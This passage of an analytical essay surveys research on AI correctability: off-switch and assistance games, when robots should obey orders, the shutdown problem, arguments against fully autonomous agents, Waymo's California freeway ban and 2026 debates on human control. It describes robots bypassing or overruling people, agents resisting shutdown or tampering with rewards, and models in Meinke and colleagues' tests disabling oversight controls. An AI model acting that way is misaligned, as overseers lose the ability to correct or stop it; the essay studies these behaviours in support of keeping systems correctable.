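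*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later proved that a reward-inferring assistant in an assistance game shuts down when it should if it knows what the person values, controls its own shutdown, and knows everything the person has observed, and if the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions require both the assistant and the person to be nearly perfect, and Carey's sign error violates the first condition.

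### When the robot knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the act is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side some private information. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The robot has code written for one of those versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

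| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a person whose computer runs version 1.0 refuses, because agreeing would yield −1 on average, while a person with version 2.0 agrees, because the average is 2. The overall average payoff is 1. The two can do better if the robot runs the older code without asking, which yields 1 on average, and asks only about the newer code. The person then knows that the robot has the newer code whenever it asks, and agrees only if the computer runs version 2.0. This raises the overall average to 1.75. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass the person half the time, even though the person makes no mistakes and both want the same thing.

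The obvious solution is for the robot to tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues proved that this works if the robot can pass on everything it has observed. The person can then make every decision, and in this example the average rises to 2. If the person can instead tell the robot everything they know, the robot never needs to defer.

Partial improvements can have the opposite of the intended effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the robot one extra message changes its best strategy from always asking to almost never asking. Another variant of the file example has three versions of the operating system. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always ask. If the person sees the whole number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the robot should run one of the two kinds of code without asking.

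Although these examples involve a single decision and asking has no drawbacks, they suggest that better communication is a reliable solution only when it is complete, which is unlikely for a machine that processes far more than anyone could read.

### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

The off-switch game covers one decision about one act. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and learns from them. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, and the robot uses IRL to infer the weights from the orders so far. Milli and colleagues measured two quantities:

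obedience = P(the robot does what the person ordered)

autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage.

Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee by 2 points and orders one of them every morning, with a noise level of β = 2. They order tea on 73 per cent of mornings and coffee, by mistake, on the rest. After a few months, a robot can be almost certain that they prefer tea, and it starts to make tea every day. Its obedience is then 73 per cent, and its autonomy advantage is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 points a day.

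Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot averages the possible sets of weights according to their probability, then takes the best action for that average. On average, it never does worse than a robot that always obeys, since obeying is always one of its options. The two robots behave identically if and only if the person never errs. Every order from a faultless person is the best action under all the weights that remain possible, so it is also the best action under their average. If the person sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise the mistakes. The share of orders it obeys then falls to the share that are correct. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by correcting them, but the longer it takes to learn the weights.

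The theoretically best robot needs a great deal of computation, so Milli and colleagues also studied a simpler one that uses the weights that make the person's orders so far most probable. This robot has no prior over the weights, so it follows the person's first order whenever any weights would make that order the best action. The best robot may refuse the same order if its prior favors a different action. A wrong value for β doesn't change the simpler robot's behavior, because β affects only the scale of the estimated weights. For the best robot, β also determines how much the orders count against the prior, so a wrong value can change what it does. The simpler method is therefore safer early on and when the engineer has misjudged how reliable the person is.

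### When the robot's model leaves something out

The tea drinker may instead be making no mistakes, and may really prefer coffee by 2 points on the 27 per cent of mornings that follow a bad night. If its model has no feature for sleep, the robot sees the same orders as before and again learns to make tea every day. Milli and colleagues write that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Here the advantage is −0.54, so the person would be better off with a robot that simply obeyed.

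A model with too few features can also make a reasonable order seem senseless. Suppose a robot can turn the heating down, leave it alone or turn it up, and the only feature in its model is warmth, which may be good or bad. Turning the heating up is best if warmth is good, and turning it down is best if not. No weight on warmth makes leaving the heating alone the single best action, so the robot will never have a reason to follow an order to leave it alone.

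Milli and colleagues tested the effect of wrong models in simulations with ten actions, ten features and β = 2. They drew the true weights at random at the start of each run and new features for every action in each round. With the correct features, the simpler robot did better than blind obedience and approached the greatest possible advantage, while its obedience declined. With some features missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than blind obedience. With extra, irrelevant features, it still approached the greatest advantage but obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, probably because the extra features gave it more ways to explain an unexpected order.

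An engineer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few, but this helps only if the longer list contains the ones that matter. For example, if the engineer never thinks to include sleep, the robot could still withhold the coffee, no matter how many irrelevant features the engineer adds.

Milli and colleagues also designed a test with which a robot can detect missing features:

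1. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds, ten in the simulations.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the action the person ordered.
3. If they do so nearly every time, the robot begins to act on its own estimates. Otherwise, it goes on obeying for good.

The test relies on the simpler robot following almost any first order. If it often can't find weights that justify even one order, its model is probably too small. In the simulations, robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

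The test detects a model that lacks many features better than one that lacks only a few. If a model has only one feature, only the actions with the most or the least of that feature can be best, so most orders won't fit the model. But with ten actions and nine random features, any of the ten actions can be best under some set of weights. A robot whose model lacked one of the ten features in the simulation would therefore pass the test and start to overrule the person.

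Carey describes a different failure, in which a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but faulty software treats them as the same action and always performs the worse one. The robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test, but it then keeps doing the wrong thing. If the better action was to shut down, the robot ignores every instruction to stop.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. The robot was meant to use the test to determine when to stop obeying by default, but both failures show that a robot can pass the test with a wrong model.

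### Keeping the switch separate from the goal

Several recent theoretical papers therefore look for ways to make a machine accept shutdown however confident it is about its goal. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

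*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains another negative result, in which a machine that simply maximises expected reward has no reason to shut down. The paper assumes that shutting down gives a reward of zero for ever, that some catastrophes give a positive reward because of flaws in the reward function, and that the machine can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum.

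*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch theorem applies only to a machine that is already trying to maximise the person's reward, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It offers a method for converting any goal into a version that leads the machine to accept updates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still uses assistance games, but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If obeying the stop command ranked above every task in this way, growing confidence about the task would not weaken the machine's reason to obey.

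*The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves out uncertainty about preferences and examines when to use a limited amount of human oversight. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as interference, with nothing to learn from it. The off-switch theorem gives no protection in that case, so the paper models a human override as a cost that doesn't depend on the goal.

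A robot that always defers also gives up some value. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that its act is good, and the person errs 3 per cent of the time. With the earlier numbers, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.6, so the robot loses about 0.1 each time it defers. But if the robot is overconfident and the true probability is only 70 per cent, acting is worth 1 and deferring 6.6. Always deferring is therefore better on average if the chance of such overconfidence is more than about 2 per cent. The robot can't reliably estimate that chance itself, because its 99 per cent already includes every doubt that its model can represent. Its designers have to estimate the chance that the model is wrong.

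## The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

Designers can rarely put a reliable figure on the chance that a machine's model of people is wrong. They could instead decide in advance how much control to give up, whatever the machine has learned. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue for such a limit. They focus on agents built on language models and don't discuss inferring rewards, so their argument is largely independent of the one from reward learning.

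### Five levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues define an AI agent as software that can make plans suited to its context when the results of its actions are uncertain. They rank agents by how much control the model has over what the program does. The last column below gives an invented example of a shop that handles refund requests.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Refund requests |
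|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | Summarises a request for a clerk |
| Router | Which prepared path to follow | What happens on each path | Sends a request to refunds or to complaints |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What kinds of thing the program does | Fills in the amount and runs the refund tool |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist | Checks the order, writes to the courier, pays and closes the case |
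| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and what new code to write and run | Nothing | Finds no tool for bank transfers, so writes one and uses it |

The paper's introduction defines full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that writes and runs new programs all day in a sealed test environment, unable to reach anything outside, is fully autonomous by the table but not by this definition. A ban on everything in the table's last row would therefore cover ordinary coding agents, which now matters a good deal. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude already wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September. The narrower ban is more workable, but it works only if the constraints hold.

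The scale also ranks systems by their control over a program, which is different from their power to do harm. A system that can only choose between "fire" and "don't fire" is a router, so it ranks below an agent that writes its own scripts to rename holiday photographs, which is at the top level.

### Why risk might rise with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the statements under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how increasing autonomy affects each one. For accuracy, a person who reads a single answer can check it and correct a mistake. If a router makes the mistake, the request goes down the wrong path, but someone can usually redirect it. In a multi-step agent, one mistake leads to another, and the combined error gets harder to find. A fully autonomous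 agent may act on a situation that doesn't exist, with nobody able to check.

Security weakens more abruptly at the last level. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent can write its own code, which can create a vulnerability that the developers never thought of.

The argument can be set out as follows:

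1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. An agent that can write and run code beyond set limits can override whatever control people have kept.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks.
4. Semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, have a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. Therefore, developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

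The first premise can't support the conclusion alone, because it applies equally to turning a router into a tool-caller. The reason for stopping at the last step comes from the second and third premises, and the third is the weakest. An appendix to the paper lists "complete automation of complex processes" among the benefits of the highest level. Mitchell and colleagues may think such benefits are too small to justify the risks, but their method can't show this, because it doesn't measure the benefits and risks it lists.

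The proposal's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for an independent check before an irreversible act. It is weaker evidence for human judgement in general, since those people relied on a second set of instruments that disagreed with the first.

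The semi-autonomous alternative allows a great deal of automation. It requires reliable ways to override an agent, clear limits on what it may do, and new methods for verifying that it stays within them. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the view that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous, and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that if anyone builds such a system, people should keep some control over it.

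### A ban on machines that set their own goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the same conclusion with a different definition of full autonomy. It uses three levels that Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set, one at level 2 also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and one at level 3 develops its own objectives. The paper defines fully autonomous AI as a level 3 system without responsible human oversight.

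The refund agent that writes its own bank-transfer tool is therefore fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, but at most level 2 by Adewumi and colleagues', since it is still trying to pay a refund. A machine that invented new aims but had only a fixed set of tools would be fully autonomous by Adewumi and colleagues' definition but not by Mitchell and colleagues'. Reward inference is harder to classify, because a robot that infers what its owner wants isn't meant to have aims of its own, but if it infers the wrong reward, it pursues an objective that nobody gave it.

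Adewumi and colleagues offer 12 arguments, including job losses, cyberattacks and people's habit of trusting machines blindly. Most of those about misaligned values fit one pattern:

1. AI that learns from human data picks up human faults, such as prejudice and deception.
2. Training by reward gives a system no reason to avoid deception when deception scores better.
3. Existing safety methods reduce these faults but don't guarantee their absence.
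4. A system that sets its own objectives could act on such faults in ways that do serious harm.
5. Responsible human oversight makes that harm less likely.
6. Therefore, AI must not be fully autonomous.

They support the third premise with tests by Meinke and colleagues (2024), in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The tests show that the behaviour is possible, but are weak evidence of how often it would occur in normal use. They also cite a count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which reported AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 after February 2023. The count comes from news reports, and the rise began soon after the launch of ChatGPT, when far more people were using and writing about AI. The count therefore can't show whether each use became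 more dangerous, or whether autonomy was the cause.

The first premise also raises a problem for the fifth. If human faults make a machine untrustworthy, they also make its human overseers less trustworthy. Oversight still helps if people and machines make different mistakes, but an overseer who shares a model's prejudice will approve its prejudiced decisions.

Adewumi and colleagues reject any date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because some of their arguments would always apply. But the ban is less strict than it sounds, because they define full autonomy by the absence of oversight. Adding oversight to any system therefore satisfies the rule, and they leave developers and others in each field to decide what that oversight should consist of.

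### What uncertainty about goals adds

Reward learning provides a separate argument, which needs neither a hostile machine nor one that writes its own code:

1. A machine that learns its goal from people can't be certain that it has learned the right one.
2. When a learned goal may be wrong, people's corrections can prevent harm and provide evidence about what they want.
3. The machine can't reliably tell when its goal has become good enough to do without corrections.
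4. Corrections work only if people are able to make them and the machine can't prevent them.
5. Therefore, machines that learn goals from people should stay correctable.

Neither paper states the first premise in this form. The premise rests on the work showing that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and that we can't separate a person's wishes from their mistakes by observing behaviour. Adewumi and colleagues come closest when they attribute reward hacking and flattery to training on human feedback and point out that people disagree about what is ethical. They use these points to show that AI may behave badly, not that the evidence doesn't determine the goal.

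The second premise comes from the off-switch game, where a robot gains by deferring to a person only if that person's decisions depend on what they want. Both papers value human intervention, but as a way to prevent harm, not as evidence about the goal. The third premise also comes from reward learning, mainly from the robots that passed a test of their own model even though the model lacked something important. Adewumi and colleagues support it indirectly by warning that hidden behaviour may surface only after a system is in use. Both papers assert the fourth premise. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say "no" when a system moves away from human goals, and call for reliable overrides.

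The conclusion that machines should remain correctable differs from a ban on full autonomy in two ways. It also covers simple machines, such as a household robot with fixed software that has learned where its owner likes the cups. And it permits an agent to write code and work alone for days, as long as someone can stop it and change its goal. It leads to the ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose only if we add their premise that an agent writing unrestricted code could escape correction.

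The argument can also apply to agents trained without demonstrations. If a program can check everything people want from a result, as with a formal proof of the right theorem, little uncertainty remains about what they want. Otherwise, the score people chose leaves some uncertainty about what they want, just as demonstrations do.

### The cost of keeping people involved

Human supervisors are inconsistent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep affect people's decisions but not software's. They also note that people are more likely to trust a system when it is wrong if it is usually right, so supervision may get worse as the system improves.

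Supervision also takes time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, and a supervisor spends 30 seconds checking each action, which adds up to more than eight hours of work. If the supervisor catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions, one gets through. If the supervisor is tired and catches only 40 per cent, three get through, and the work takes just as long. Now suppose that software selects the 50 riskiest actions, including four of the harmful ones, and a fresh supervisor catches 90 per cent of those four. On average 1.4 harmful actions get through, after only 25 minutes of work. Selective checks look better in this invented example, but only because the software recognises most of the harmful actions, which a system with a wrong idea of what people value may not do.

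Adewumi and colleagues describe why some people would remove the human supervisor altogether. These people argue that humans are a bottleneck and that society would advance faster without them in the loop. Adewumi and colleagues reply that this would leave people with no meaningful contribution to make. That is a serious objection to a world run by machines, but it doesn't address the argument that an autonomous machine should do a dangerous or tedious job because it would do less harm than a person.

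### Waymo's safety record and its freeway ban

Driverless cars are the best-known example of such a machine. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company has an interest in that result, but if it is even roughly right, a rule requiring human drivers could easily cause more injuries than it prevented.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The order followed incidents in which three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another apparently tried to get past a Highway Patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrections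 had not solved the problem. Waymo said that the construction-site incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was its second halt in California that year.

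The low crash rate and the ban are compatible, because a machine can be much safer than people overall and still have a specific fault that somebody needs to correct. Freeway construction zones make up a small part of a company's driving, so its average crash rate is weak evidence of how safe its cars are there. A fault in shared software can also recur across a fleet, as it may have done with the three cars at Burlingame, whereas one driver's inattention doesn't spread to thousands of others.

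Officials corrected the problem without anyone having to supervise every trip. They watched for patterns, withdrew permission to drive on one kind of road, and required evidence of a remedy before restoring it. The cars are highly autonomous on each trip, but the fleet remains under human control. This arrangement avoids most of the tedium of constant supervision. However, the correction comes after the mistake, so a car that enters a construction zone could kill a worker before any official hears of it. The repetition between May and November also shows that stopping a machine is easier than repairing it.

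### Public positions in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that he hopes to include in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. This is close to correctability, and doesn't require a person to approve each action. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

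The government's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute was also concerned that oversight might not keep pace as AI takes over more of the work of developing AI. These concerns are a practical reason to keep systems correctable, even if a machine's goal comes from somewhere other than human behaviour.

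Leaders of AI companies were meanwhile arguing about whether people should ever hand decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters of this view argue, for example, that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the statistics favour self-driving cars. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called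 a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied publicly the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will to AI. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

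Waymo's record supports the distinction between tasks and government. People broadly agree on what counts as a road injury, and a regulator outside the system can take the cars off a freeway. Government has no comparable measure of success, and a machine that governed might control the institutions that could remove it. The distinction is less clear for one task Amodei singled out, building the next generation of AI. That work is technical, but if machines did it with too little supervision, their abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to control them.

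Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the larger danger is resignation. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says the industry largely accepts machines taking control of companies and governing bodies because people assume it is inevitable, rather than because they agree it is good.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. Written with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, it calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if each company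 judges its own safeguards, but too dismissive if an independent body sets the thresholds and can refuse permission. The proposal also limits capability, whereas Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with autonomy. A system well below any cap on capability could still do great harm if nobody could stop it.
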